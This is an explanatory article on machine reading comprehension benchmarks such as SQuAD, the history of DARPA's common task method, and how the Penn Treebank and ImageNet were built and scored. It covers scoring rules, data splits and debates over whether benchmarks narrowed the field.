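# Reading comprehension benchmarks and how labelled datasets drove progress in natural language processing

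## What a reading comprehension benchmark consists of

In machine reading comprehension, a computer program receives a passage of text and a question about it, and must return the answer. A reading comprehension benchmark is a public test of this task. It consists of a fixed set of passages, questions and answers, a rule for scoring each program's answers, and usually a ranking of the programs.

Researchers have tested computer programs with questions about stories since the 1970s, though for most of that time their question sets were small. The best-known large one, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), appeared in 2016 with more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. Datasets like it raise the questions of how much shared, labelled data contributed to progress in language processing, compared with better models and faster machines, and what we learn about a new system's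 ability to read when it scores higher than the last one.

### One question from start to finish

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the dataset, illustrates the task with a short passage on precipitation. The first sentence defines precipitation as a product of condensing water vapour "that falls under gravity". The rest lists the main forms of precipitation, describes how droplets merge inside a cloud, and explains what showers are. The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity".

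A person sees this at once, but a program has to work it out in steps, starting with finding the right sentence. The question and the opening sentence share the word "precipitation" and, once the program strips the ending from "falls", the word "fall". The sentence about merging droplets also mentions precipitation and describes a cause, but it explains why rain forms, not why it falls.

Next the program must choose a continuous stretch of words from the opening sentence, which has 17 words and therefore 153 possible stretches (17 × 18 / 2). These include "condensation" and "atmospheric water vapor", which both relate to where rain comes from. The sentence doesn't contain the word "cause", but "under", which often marks a place, as in "under the table", marks a cause here. A program that makes this inference can use it to choose "gravity" over the other 152 candidates.

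A scoring program awards the point for "gravity" because the word matches the stored answer. It does not check how the answer was produced. A program could earn the same point without using the passage if "fall" and "gravity" had often appeared together in other texts it had processed.

That possibility matters more in reading comprehension than in question answering in general. *Neural Reading Comprehension and Beyond* (Chen, 2018) separates the two by their goals. People who build question-answering systems want the right answer from any source, such as a database or the whole web. Reading comprehension researchers use the answer to measure how well a system has understood one given text.

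### Why researchers took over a test for schoolchildren

Teachers cannot observe understanding directly, so they ask questions. In a 1977 passage that Chen quotes, Wendy Lehnert, who built an early program for answering questions about stories, argued for testing machines the same way. She called the ability to answer questions "the strongest possible demonstration of understanding" because a question can probe any aspect of a text, and she saw no reason to demand less of a computer than of a person.

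Chen also argues that a reading question can test several components of language processing together. Researchers had long tested these one at a time: telling nouns from verbs, spotting names, working out the grammar of a sentence, and deciding who a pronoun refers to. In one children's story, a girl named Alyssa arrives at a beach, and a few sentences later the text reads "She's now in Miami." To answer "What city is Alyssa in?", a system has to find that sentence, connect "she" with Alyssa, and recognise Miami as a city.

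School tests also had practical advantages. *Deep Read* (Hirschman, Light and colleagues, 1999) used a commercial set of remedial reading exercises for grades three to six. Each exercise is a simulated news story with who, what, when, where and why questions. One story is about how the Library of Congress burned down in 1814 and started again with Thomas Jefferson's books, and one of its questions is "Who gave books to the new library?" Such tests are "found" material, meaning that somebody else has already written the questions and the answer key. Measures of how well children do on them also already exist, and outsiders can understand a comparison with children more intuitively than the field's technical measures. School tests also come in levels, so researchers can move to harder ones as their systems improve.

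Clark and Etzioni (2016), in *My Computer Is an Honor Student*, make a similar case for school examinations in science and mathematics. They also answer an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who points out that examiners write for people and so leave out whatever every person knows. No examiner asks, for example, whether you can fit a watermelon into a bag by folding it. Clark and Etzioni reply that exams still test such knowledge indirectly. One fourth-grade question asks which property a student can most likely identify by reaching into a bag of smooth objects without looking. Choosing the right answer, shape, requires knowing what touch can detect. Such hand-picked examples show that some exam questions require everyday knowledge, but not how much of that knowledge an exam covers.

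*Position* (2025), whose full title calls for an end to human tests for AI, extends this objection. Test designers calibrate an educational test to a particular population, and without new evidence nobody knows what it measures in a language model. School tests are still convenient, but this weakens the inference that a machine can read because it earned a score that would show a child can.

SQuAD follows the format of a school reading test, but its questions were written by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through an online marketplace. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore had no published children's results to use for comparison and had to collect extra human answers.

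### Labels and the four parts of a benchmark

Researchers use the stored answers in a benchmark to train systems as well as to mark their responses. They call each stored answer a label, a term that covers any answer or category that a person or an automatic procedure attaches to an example. The label for a photograph may be the name of the object in it, and the label for the precipitation item is "gravity".

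Learning from labels is called supervised learning, which Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML v0 Supplement ML Primer* (2021) compares to a matching game. Training uses many inputs and their correct labels to estimate the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. For reading comprehension, the input is a passage *p* and a question *q*, and the label is the answer *a*. Chen writes the goal as a function *f* : (*p*, *q*) → *a*, which the model must learn from a collection of such triples and then apply to new passages and questions.

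Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components of a benchmark, and SQuAD has all of them:

- a task, which fixes what the system must predict (here, the words in the passage that answer the question);
- a standard dataset, split into one portion for training and another for evaluation;
- a scoring rule that a computer can apply;
- a public ranking, or leaderboard, of the systems by score.

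These let groups that have never met work on the same problem and compare results, an arrangement known as the common task method.

### Four answer formats and how they score

The scoring rule depends heavily on the form of the answer. Hirschman and colleagues wanted scoring to be automatic and comparable with human marks, and new answer keys to take little effort to prepare. These aims are easy to meet for some kinds of answer and very hard for others. Chen sorts reading tasks into four formats, with examples from four datasets.

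| Format | Dataset | Example question | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | MCTest | What did the cowgirl do before buying new boots? (ate an orange; ate a strawberry; called her friend; smoked a cigarette) | smoked a cigarette |
| Cloze | CNN/Daily Mail | Characters in "____" movies have gradually become more diverse | @entity6 (a code that replaces a name) |
| Span | SQuAD | Which NFL team won Super Bowl 50? | Denver Broncos |
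| Free text | NarrativeQA | How is Oscar related to Dana? | He is her son |

Multiple choice is the simplest format to score. The score is accuracy, the share of questions the system answers correctly, and blind guessing among four options scores 25% on average. The questions can be about almost anything, since the answer need not appear in the text. But someone has to write plausible wrong options, and *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), a survey of the field, notes that the list of candidates gives a system information it can use.

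A cloze question is a sentence with a word or name removed, which the system must restore. Accuracy works here too, because the answer is one particular word or name. A program can produce huge numbers of these questions by deleting words from existing text. But Rajpurkar and colleagues observe that the passage often only suggests the missing word, whereas in SQuAD the passage is supposed to determine the answer. The codes in the CNN/Daily Mail questions are meant to stop a system from filling the gap using general knowledge, for example about famous films.

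A span answer is a continuous stretch of words copied from the passage. A program can still score it by comparing two strings of words, but people disagree about where an answer begins and ends. For example, one person selects "monsoon trough" and another selects "movement of the monsoon trough", though neither has misread the passage. SQuAD's scoring rule therefore accepts several people's answers and gives partial credit for shared words. The format also excludes some good questions. The answer to "How many friends does Alyssa have in this story?" is 3, which a reader gets by counting names, but "3" may not appear in the passage.

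Free-text answers remove that restriction but are harder to score. If the accepted answer is "He is her son", then "Dana is his mother" is just as correct but shares only one word with it, while "He is her brother" is wrong but shares three words out of four. Researchers commonly use word-overlap measures borrowed from machine translation and summarisation, which misjudge such cases, and Chen reports no consensus on a better measure. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), which covers 57 reading tasks, finds that multiple-choice and cloze tasks nearly always use accuracy, while span and free-text tasks have no preferred measure.

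A designer who wants easy, undisputed scoring has to accept a narrower range of questions. SQuAD's span format is a compromise between ease of scoring and range of questions.

### Training, development and test sets

A system that has seen a question together with its answer can answer it from memory, so designers divide the data before anyone builds a model. Rajpurkar and colleagues drew 536 articles at random from 10,000 prominent ones in the English Wikipedia and assigned 80% of them to a training set, 10% to a development set and 10% to a test set. They divided the data by article rather than by question, so if the article on oxygen is in the test set, no question about any of its paragraphs is in the training set.

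Builders use the training set to fit the model's weights. They use the development set to make choices like how large the model should be, how long to train it, and which version to keep. They use the test set to measure the final score.

One held-back set is enough to detect a system that memorises, but a second is needed to measure accuracy fairly after a team has used the first to choose between versions of its system. Suppose a team builds fifty versions, each of which would answer 70% of all questions of this kind correctly, and tests them all on the same 1,000 questions. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. If the versions make their errors independently, the top version will score about 73%, even though it is no better than the others. Real versions of one system share many of their errors, which makes the effect smaller. The team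 can get an unbiased estimate of accuracy by choosing a version on the development set and then scoring it once on fresh questions.

This works only if the test set stays fresh, and the surest way to keep it fresh is to keep it secret. *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017) describes the procedure for SQuAD. A team develops its system on the public data and submits the program, which the organisers run on test questions that nobody outside can read. They can also run it again later on new test questions. *AdversarialQA*, another collection of reading questions, lets anyone download the test questions without the answers and upload predictions for scoring. This is easier for everybody, but a team can study the questions and could in principle answer them by hand.

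Many benchmarks have had public test sets. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt recalls that statisticians prescribed locking test sets in a vault, while machine learning researchers put them on the internet for everyone to use.

The final score goes on the leaderboard. On the website of the *Stanford Question Answering Dataset* each row gives a system's rank, its date, the team behind it and its scores, with human performance in a row at the top. The score itself is an average over the test questions:

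score(*f*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *c*(*f*(*pᵢ*, *qᵢ*), *aᵢ*)

Here *f* is the system, *n* is the number of test questions, and *c* is the credit, from 0 to 1, that the scoring rule gives for the system's answer to question *i* when the accepted answer is *aᵢ*. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the same average with errors in place of credits. They treat it as an estimate of the system's unobservable average performance on an endless supply of new questions from the same source. They say the estimate is sound if the test questions are independent of the system, are drawn independently from one source, and are numerous enough.

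For SQuAD, "the same source" means only questions that crowdworkers in the United States and Canada wrote about paragraphs from prominent Wikipedia articles, with answers they could highlight in the text. A good test score is evidence that a system can answer more questions of that sort. Claiming that it can read contracts or novels, or that it understands what it reads, requires further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask researchers to state each assumption and look for evidence for and against it.

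## How shared tests became the way language research is judged

The common task method began as a way to manage research money. In 1986 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, opened a speech recognition programme in which every group worked on the same problem and took the same test. DARPA later ran programmes on understanding messages, searching documents and translating text in much the same way. The practice spread well beyond the agency. Few papers on language processing included an evaluation in the early 1990s, but nearly all did ten years later.

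### How a common task works

The sponsor first defines the task and what falls outside it. According to Doddington's *The DARPA Methodology* (1992), DARPA's machine translation programme covered algorithms that translate text from one language into another. It excluded tools that help a human translator, for example by letting the translator correct a machine's draft, so a group could not enter even an excellent tool of that kind.

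The sponsor then gives every group the same data. For speech, DARPA paid for a set of recordings called TIMIT, after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the data behind machine learning, 630 people each read ten sentences aloud, such as "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year." The recordings total about five hours. A first version came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, and TIMIT already had separate training and test sets. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men and 92% were white, so a good score on TIMIT was weak evidence that a system would work for other speakers.

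For a formal evaluation, a neutral body keeps the test answers to itself. In DARPA's programmes this was often the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The groups run their systems on the test material and send in the output, and the neutral body scores all of it with one program that everybody has agreed on beforehand. In speech recognition the usual score is the word error rate:

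word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words the speaker said. If the speaker says "This was easy for us" and the system writes "This is easy for", it replaced one word and left out another, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%.

Afterwards the groups meet with the sponsor and each explains what it did. Before the next round, its competitors can adopt whatever lowered the error rate. In *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, Mark Liberman (2018) argues that common tasks built large research communities across organisations and national borders, and that people tend to overlook this when they explain how AI moved from hand-written rules to machine learning.

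### Pierce's attacks and the loss of funding

DARPA chose such a strict arrangement because funders had lost confidence in the field. Computational linguistics had grown out of machine translation, which Hirst (2013) traces to a 1949 memorandum by the science administrator Warren Weaver. By the mid-1960s the US government had funded translation research for years, and a National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the results. Its chairman was John R. Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor.

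According to *Fred Jelinek* (2010), Liberman's obituary of the speech researcher, the committee's 1966 ALPAC report led the government to stop funding machine translation. The report also recommended basic research in computational linguistics, whose challenges it compared to those of particle physics.

In 1969 Pierce criticized speech recognition research in a letter to an acoustics journal. He compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline and wrote: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He complained that a typical group built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything they could build on. Such work, he wrote, was "an experience, not an experiment." He also argued that no machine could take general dictation without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, which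 implied that engineers should stop and wait for the science.

Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than the report. Most American companies and universities either left speech recognition or retreated to very limited problems, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary. The agency that became DARPA started a speech project in 1971, but it ended its support in the mid-1970s and did not resume it for ten years.

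### Jelinek at IBM and Wayne at DARPA

Fred Jelinek joined IBM in 1972 and led its work on general dictation, which Pierce had called impossible. He was an information theorist, and his group relied on counts, such as how often one word follows the few words before it. Many linguists and AI researchers thought such counts were irrelevant. In the late 1970s, Liberman suggested that Kenneth Church, then a student at MIT, attach probabilities to his grammar rules. Church replied by quoting one of his professors, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." Church later became a leading advocate of statistical methods.

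IBM's group compared rival algorithms on fixed training and test data, using an automatic score. This dealt with Pierce's complaint about experiments, since anyone who changed one part of a system could see whether the change helped. It did not address his demand for scientific foundations. Jelinek also wanted to share data with outsiders, partly to cut his group's costs. In 1989 IBM donated the text it had used in its translation research, a collection of Canadian parliamentary debates in matched English and French.

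Charles Wayne, who started DARPA's speech programme in 1986, adopted IBM's way of working and had research groups compete using it. Funders distrusted AI because its results had often fallen short of what was promised, and a score from a neutral judge was hard to exaggerate. A talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) describes the method as originally "an attempt to ensure against fraud".

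Researchers had shared test data before DARPA became involved. In 1959 Bill Highleyman of Bell Laboratories was working with a collection of handwritten characters that other groups later used to test their own recognition methods. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, benchmarks were little used through the 1970s and became popular only in the late 1980s. DARPA added a regular schedule, a neutral scorer and a sponsor who judged success by the scores.

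The name "common task method" probably came from DARPA, though some later writers credit Liberman with it. In his obituary of Jelinek, Liberman puts the phrase in quotation marks and ties it to DARPA. AAAI, the main American association for AI research, also refers to "DARPA's Common Task Method" in its summary of an article by Liberman and Wayne.

### From speech to reading and searching

A speech recogniser's output can be checked against the words the speaker said, but a program that is supposed to understand a text has no such obvious target. When researchers held a workshop on the problem at the end of 1988, there was little agreement in the field about training and test sets, and groups that did evaluate their systems often compared them only with earlier versions of the same systems.

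DARPA's Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) got around this by narrowing the task. Sundheim (1992), in *Message Understanding*, explains that the organisers treated understanding as information extraction, in which a program reads a text and picks out who did what, where and when. The first texts were paragraph-length naval messages, and later ones were longer newswire articles. In effect, a MUC system answered the same few questions about every text, much as systems did in the reading tests that came later. However, a system could do well without handling anything the organisers had not asked for.

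Document search posed a different difficulty because nobody can read a large collection in full for every query. In the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST launched in 1992, systems rank the documents in such a collection by relevance to each query. NIST's assessors read only the documents that at least one entrant ranked near the top, and the scoring treats the rest as irrelevant.

Evaluators then measure precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that the system returned. If a system returns 50 documents, 20 of them relevant, from a collection that holds 40 relevant documents, its precision is 40% and its recall is 50%. Evaluators often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is about 44% here. Recall is less reliable because the assessors may have missed relevant documents that no entrant found. If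 a new system finds those documents, the scoring program marks them as errors.

The groups that took part in the first round helped decide what counted as a right answer for everyone who used the collection later. In *Automatic language and information processing*, Sparck Jones (2001) acknowledged that DARPA's evaluations had raised the stakes and that people credited them with better performance, but noted that these controlled laboratory tests rested on very strong assumptions.

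The method also needed data that everyone could get. The Linguistic Data Consortium opened in 1992 because limited access to shareable data was holding research back, as Cieri, Liberman and colleagues recall in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (2022).

### What funders gained and how researchers changed

A funder could now plot error rates year by year. Liberman considers this perhaps the method's greatest advantage, because proof of gradual progress justified steady funding for decades, even when the research had not yet led to a product that people badly wanted. The method also made it easier for new groups to start working on speech, since they no longer had to invent a problem and record their own speakers.

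Researchers disliked the frequent tests at first, and many complained that they felt as if they were back in kindergarten. But *Datasets* quotes Church's recollection that people who had objected to being tested twice a year "began to evaluate themselves every hour." Church calls this hill climbing, where researchers change one thing, test again, and keep the change if the score improves. This method suits small, certain gains, but an idea that needs three years of work to beat the existing systems looks like a failure until then.

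Liberman wrote in 2010 that the small gains had accumulated over several decades until speech recognition and machine translation were workable in many applications, "without any major breakthroughs". If he is right, Pierce was wrong to insist that the science had to come first. *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) reports a broader claim by the statistician David Donoho that some of the rapid progress in data science and AI came from shared data, shared code and competitive challenges.

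Neither account isolates the effect of the tests. AAAI's summary also credits larger datasets, faster computers and strong multiyear funding, all of which arrived in the same decades, and there is no comparable field without common tests to compare against. Testimony from individual converts has the same weakness. Bob Moore, a specialist in formal grammars, says in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that he heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was sure the statistical approach could not be useful. He came to appreciate it after about 1989, when he began to see Jelinek often at DARPA meetings and other events. His account is good evidence that the meetings brought rival schools together, but it doesn't show whether the scores or the conversations changed his mind.

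### What researchers remember

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language-processing researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), speaking to each for about an hour between November 2022 and May 2023. They found some participants through other interviewees' suggestions and deliberately varied career stage, region and research area. About two-thirds worked in universities. The team sorted the interview material into themes and checked its account of the field against publication records.

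Senior academics remembered a small field that lived on "patient money" from DARPA, grants that required no deliverables. Groups showed toy demonstrations, and colleagues judged them by whether any machine had done the same thing before. Everybody knew everybody, so researchers often relied on reputation where they now rely on scores. The interviewees said benchmarks became prominent in the late 1990s and early 2000s, after the release of the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked by hand. One credited Anthony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001, and summed up his policy as "show me the metrics".

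That is about fifteen years after Wayne's programme began. The dates are compatible if formal scoring started in speech research and became a general condition of DARPA money only in Tether's time. Other interviewees did name Wayne. But the evidence for the early years is thin, because only about six of the 26 interviewees were late-career academics, and both "patient money" and "show me the metrics" came from one person.

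The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether the change was good. Some missed the old appetite for risk and blamed the focus on scores for the neglect of neural networks until about 2011. Others said that benchmarks brought people together, and that measurement had helped the field drop poorly performing techniques that people liked for their elegance. They agreed more about the present. Many still found benchmarks necessary, but nearly all found them increasingly insufficient. One said the immediate goal of a typical paper was to get "another 2%" and the boldface entry in the results table.

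### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarking prepared the way for deep learning, the training of large neural networks with many layers, and then left little room for other approaches. In other sciences, colleagues judge work through peer review and citation, weighing many qualities over several years, such as accuracy, simplicity, cost and explanatory value. Koch and Peterson call this organic evaluation. A benchmark is a formal evaluation, which is more typical of applied work such as clinical trials. It gives quick and clear results but measures only one or a few qualities.

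According to Koch and Peterson, AI researchers set their own agenda until the late 1980s and split into camps that could not settle their disputes. Benchmarks then directed them towards predictive accuracy on tasks that the military and industry cared about, which drew in people from statistics and machine learning. Deep learning took over from 2012. Koch and Peterson attribute this to larger datasets and faster computers, which helped it more than its rivals, and not to any major intellectual advance.

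Judging methods by accuracy alone narrows research, because a slightly more accurate method beats one that is cheaper to run or easier to explain. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* also describes a feedback loop. Large neural networks are hard to interpret, so reviewers have trouble judging them on anything except their scores, which makes the scores matter even more. Koch and Peterson compare the result to a farm with a single crop, which can be very productive but has little variety. Control over the tests is also concentrated. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch discusses a study in which about a dozen institutions had produced the datasets that accounted for at least half of all recorded use.

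The history of neural networks complicates this argument. According to *Datasets*, support vector machines, a rival method, matched neural networks on the digit-recognition benchmarks of the 1990s, which was one reason interest in neural networks dwindled. Neural networks were clearly better only on newer benchmarks such as ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Ranking by accuracy therefore favoured them only once datasets were large. This fits Koch and Peterson's point about data and computing power, but it means benchmarking alone did not lead researchers to adopt deep learning.

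Defenders of shared scores reply that the older way of judging work also had serious faults. When Church was preparing an early paper on part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), people told him that the field had already solved tagging and the rest of syntax. Such claims were hard to challenge without a common test. Church presented the paper in 1988 anyway, and the audience welcomed a system that worked and could stand up to a credible evaluation.

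Scores can also help people without connections. In 2006 the film company Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of its customers' ratings, and 5,169 teams took part. A contestant using the name Simon Funk drew attention to matrix factorisation, which describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Researchers had proposed the technique for films in 1998, but it was not clear that it beat the usual method of looking up similar customers or films. *Datasets* argues that the public ranking helped establish that it did. A field that relied on reputation, like the one the senior interviewees remembered, would have had more trouble judging an entrant with a pseudonym. It would also have had trouble judging the work of so many researchers. Gururaja and colleagues count 715 authors at the main publication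 venues for language research in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022.

These examples rebut the charge that benchmarks only entrench insiders, but not the charge that they neglect everything except accuracy. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt accepts much of the criticism of benchmarks, including that they give big technology companies a structural advantage, but he still considers it undeniable that they have driven progress.

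The protection against empty claims also depended on who ran the test. Wayne's sponsor chose the task and the entrants had to accept it, whereas a company announcing a new model can choose which results to highlight. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) concludes that these benchmarks now serve market positioning more than measurement. Many are said to measure general knowledge or reasoning, although they mostly test science and technical subjects, especially mathematics.

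## How the Penn Treebank and ImageNet were built and what they changed

When Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced SQuAD, they named two earlier labelled datasets that had driven progress in their fields: the Penn Treebank, for analysing grammar, and ImageNet, for recognising objects in photographs.

In both projects a computer proposed labels and people checked them. This kept the work affordable but also affected what the labels mean. Scores on tests built from the two collections rose steeply. Processors and models improved in the same years, so we can't tell from the rise alone what the datasets contributed.

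### Tags and trees

The Penn Treebank project started at the University of Pennsylvania in 1989. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) report that by late 1992 it had labelled about 4.9 million words with their parts of speech and about 2.9 million with sentence structure. About three million words came from Dow Jones newswire stories. The rest included the Brown Corpus (an older collection of American prose), farming bulletins, IBM manuals and messages from one of DARPA's Message Understanding Conferences.

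NLP-progress' *Constituency parsing*, a web page that tracks scores in this area, uses "John sees Bill" as its example sentence. In the Treebank's notation, each word first gets a part-of-speech tag:

John/NNP sees/VBZ Bill/NNP

NNP stands for a singular proper noun, and VBZ for a verb in the third person singular of the present tense. Brackets then group the words into phrases:

(S (NP John) (VP sees (NP Bill)))

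The whole sentence (S) consists of a noun phrase (NP) and a verb phrase (VP), and the verb phrase contains a second noun phrase. Linguists draw this nesting as an upside-down tree, which is where the name "treebank" comes from. A program that works out the tree for a new sentence is called a parser.

The Treebank has 36 part-of-speech tags, plus 12 for punctuation and currency symbols. The Brown Corpus had 87 simple tags, and later projects used up to 197. Marcus and colleagues cut the number because they expected people to use the data for statistics. A statistical tagger may need to estimate how often each tag follows every tag, including itself. With 36 tags there are 1,296 ordered pairs, but with 87 there are 7,569, and many of those will be too rare to count reliably.

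The Penn Treebank's designers shortened the Brown Corpus tag list mostly by removing distinctions that a user could recover in some other way. The Brown Corpus has special tags for the forms of "have", "do" and "be", but the word itself shows which verb it is. The Treebank also doesn't tag "you" differently as a subject and as an object, because its position in the tree shows which it is. A shorter list also left less room for inconsistency. In the Brown Corpus, "there" and "now" are always tagged as adverbs, while "here" and "then" are sometimes tagged as adverbs and sometimes as "nominal adverbs", even in identical contexts. When an annotator could not decide, the Treebank allowed two tags on one word.

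### Correcting a program's guess

PARTS, Kenneth Church's statistical tagger from Bell Laboratories, assigned the initial tags. After conversion to the Treebank's shorter list, 7% to 9% of these tags were wrong. An annotator then corrected each wrong tag by placing the cursor on it and typing the right one.

Marcus and colleagues chose this procedure after an experiment at the start of the project. Four annotators, all with graduate training in linguistics, worked on eight 2,000-word samples from the Brown Corpus. Each tagged four samples from scratch and then corrected the program's tags in the other four.

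| | Tagging from scratch | Correcting the program |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per 1,000 words | 44 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Disagreement between annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Errors against a carefully checked version | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Two correctors can agree because both overlooked the same wrong guess, so lower disagreement alone would not have justified the method. But the correctors also made fewer errors when their work was compared with a checked version.

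The experiment favoured correcting in two ways. The annotators had trained for 15 hours on correcting and only six on tagging, and they always did the correcting last, when they had more practice. But the difference in speed was so large that these advantages probably don't explain all of it. At the measured rates, 4.9 million words would take about 3,600 hours to tag by hand and about 1,600 hours to correct.

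A parser called Fidditch produced the first draft of each tree. It gave exactly one analysis of each sentence and left a phrase unattached when it could not determine where the phrase belonged, so much of the annotators' work was joining fragments. The team simplified the parser's output before giving it to the annotators, because there was evidence that they worked much faster on simpler trees. It also decided not to require distinctions that the parser did not make. The detail in the trees therefore depended partly on what a 1980s parser could produce and on what the project could afford. Annotators later proofread more than a million words of trees at about 4,000 words an hour, a pace that let them catch gross errors but not reconsider where every prepositional phrase belonged.

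Taylor, Marcus and Santorini recall in *The Penn Treebank* that many users soon asked for trees that show who did what to whom. In "What is Tim eating?", for example, "what" stands at the front of the sentence but refers to the thing eaten. The project's second phase added invisible placeholders that link such words to the position where a reader interprets them. The team also tried to distinguish in the trees between phrases a verb requires and optional ones, but gave up because it could not find a reliable test. By 1996 the project had tagged about 7 million words and produced the richer trees for more than 2 million words.

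### How to score a tree

A parser's tree is rarely all right or all wrong, so researchers compare it with the annotators' tree bracket by bracket. *Statistical Parsing* (2017), a set of university course notes, treats each bracket as a label with a first and a last word. A bracket matches if all three are the same in both trees. Part-of-speech tags do not count. The score is the F1 measure that document search also uses, here applied to brackets:

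F1 = 2 × matches / (parser brackets + reference brackets)

Suppose the parser produces 10 brackets, the reference tree has 12, and 9 match. Precision is 9/10, or 90%, and recall is 9/12, or 75%. F1 is 18/22, or 81.8%.

A parse with the wrong meaning can still score high on this measure. "I saw a man with a telescope" can mean that I used the telescope or that the man had it. In the Treebank's style, the tree for the first meaning has six brackets. The tree for the second has the same six and one more, a noun phrase that covers "a man with a telescope". If the annotators chose the first meaning and the parser chose the second, all six reference brackets match and F1 is 12/13, or 92.3%. A parser can therefore average above 90% and still get the meaning of many sentences wrong.

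### Thirty years of scores on one set of trees

Researchers settled on a fixed division of the Treebank's Wall Street Journal text. They train parsers on sections 2 to 21, usually use section 22 or section 0 to choose between versions, and report the score on section 23.

The simplest way to get a grammar from the training trees is to count how often each rule occurs. The probability that a noun phrase consists of an article and a noun, for example, is the share of noun phrases in the trees that have that form. Such a parser scores only 73%, because it applies each rule without regard to the surrounding context. *Statistical Parsing* gives an example with two prepositional phrases in a row, "the man in the car with the dog". The parser can prefer a nested structure that never occurs in the training trees because each of its parts is common.

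Labelling each phrase with the phrase that contains it raises the score to about 77%. Better parsers also record each phrase's most important word. A parser can then learn from "fed the mogwai after midnight" that phrases beginning with "after" usually belong to the verb.

The table combines these figures with scores from NLP-progress and from *Parsing (State of the art)*, a list kept by the Association for Computational Linguistics.

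| Parser | F1 on section 23 |
|---|---|
| Rule counts from the trees, unmodified | 73% |
| Rule counts with the containing phrase added | about 77% |
| Charniak and Johnson (2005) | 91.4% |
| The same, further trained on its own analyses of about 2 million raw sentences (2006) | 92.1% |
| CRF Parser (2020) | 94.1% |
| The same with BERT (2020) | 95.7% |
| Span Attention with XLNet (2020) | 96.4% |

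BERT and XLNet are pretrained models, which means they had learned from large amounts of unlabelled text before anyone trained them on trees. The two CRF Parser scores give an idea of how much pretraining helps. With BERT, the gap to a perfect score shrinks by roughly a quarter, from 5.9 to 4.3 points.

All the parsers in the table learned from essentially the same labelled trees, about a million words of newspaper text. The rise from 73% to 96% therefore came from better use of the same labels, from unlabelled text, and from the computing power needed to process that text, rather than from more labels. The trees were still necessary, because the parsers learned from them what a correct analysis looks like.

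A parser could also have improved on section 23 by adapting to the habits of one newspaper. In *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*, Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019) examined how well parsers work on other kinds of text by training them on one collection of trees and testing them on others without further training. The others included the Brown Corpus, web text and Genia, a collection of biomedical abstracts.

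Neural parsers generalised from the Wall Street Journal to other kinds of writing about as well as older parsers did. Pretraining raised scores on every kind of text, but the relative improvement was no larger on unfamiliar text than on familiar text.

### How ImageNet was built

Computer vision had nothing of comparable size in the 2000s. Caltech 101, one standard collection, had 101 categories, and researchers commonly trained on 15 to 30 images of each. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) set out to collect 500 to 1,000 images each for most of the roughly 80,000 noun concepts in WordNet.

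WordNet is a database that groups English words by meaning. "Car" and "automobile" share one entry, while "bank" has separate entries for the side of a river and the financial institution. It arranges the entries in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a kind of working dog, a working dog is a kind of dog, and so on up to mammal. WordNet gave Deng and colleagues a ready-made list of categories with definitions.

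The ImageNet team collected candidate images by entering the words for each category into several image search engines. To get more results, they added words from broader categories, turning "whippet" into "whippet dog", for example, and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about 10% of image search results were accurate at the time, so they gathered more than 10,000 candidates per category on average.

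Crowdworkers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk then checked the candidate images. Each worker saw a category's definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of images, and marked the images that contained the object. Several workers judged each image. The number of votes needed depended on the category, because fewer people can recognise a Burmese cat than a cat. Deng and colleagues first had at least ten people judge a sample of images from each category, and used the results to estimate the probability that an image belonged to the category given its votes. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that an image showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. The system collected votes on each remaining image until this probability was high enough.

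The first version of ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. A separate group checked a sample and found that 99.7% were correct. *Datasets* estimates that about 49,000 people from 167 countries eventually worked on the project. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the collection had grown to 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

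### What the workers actually confirmed

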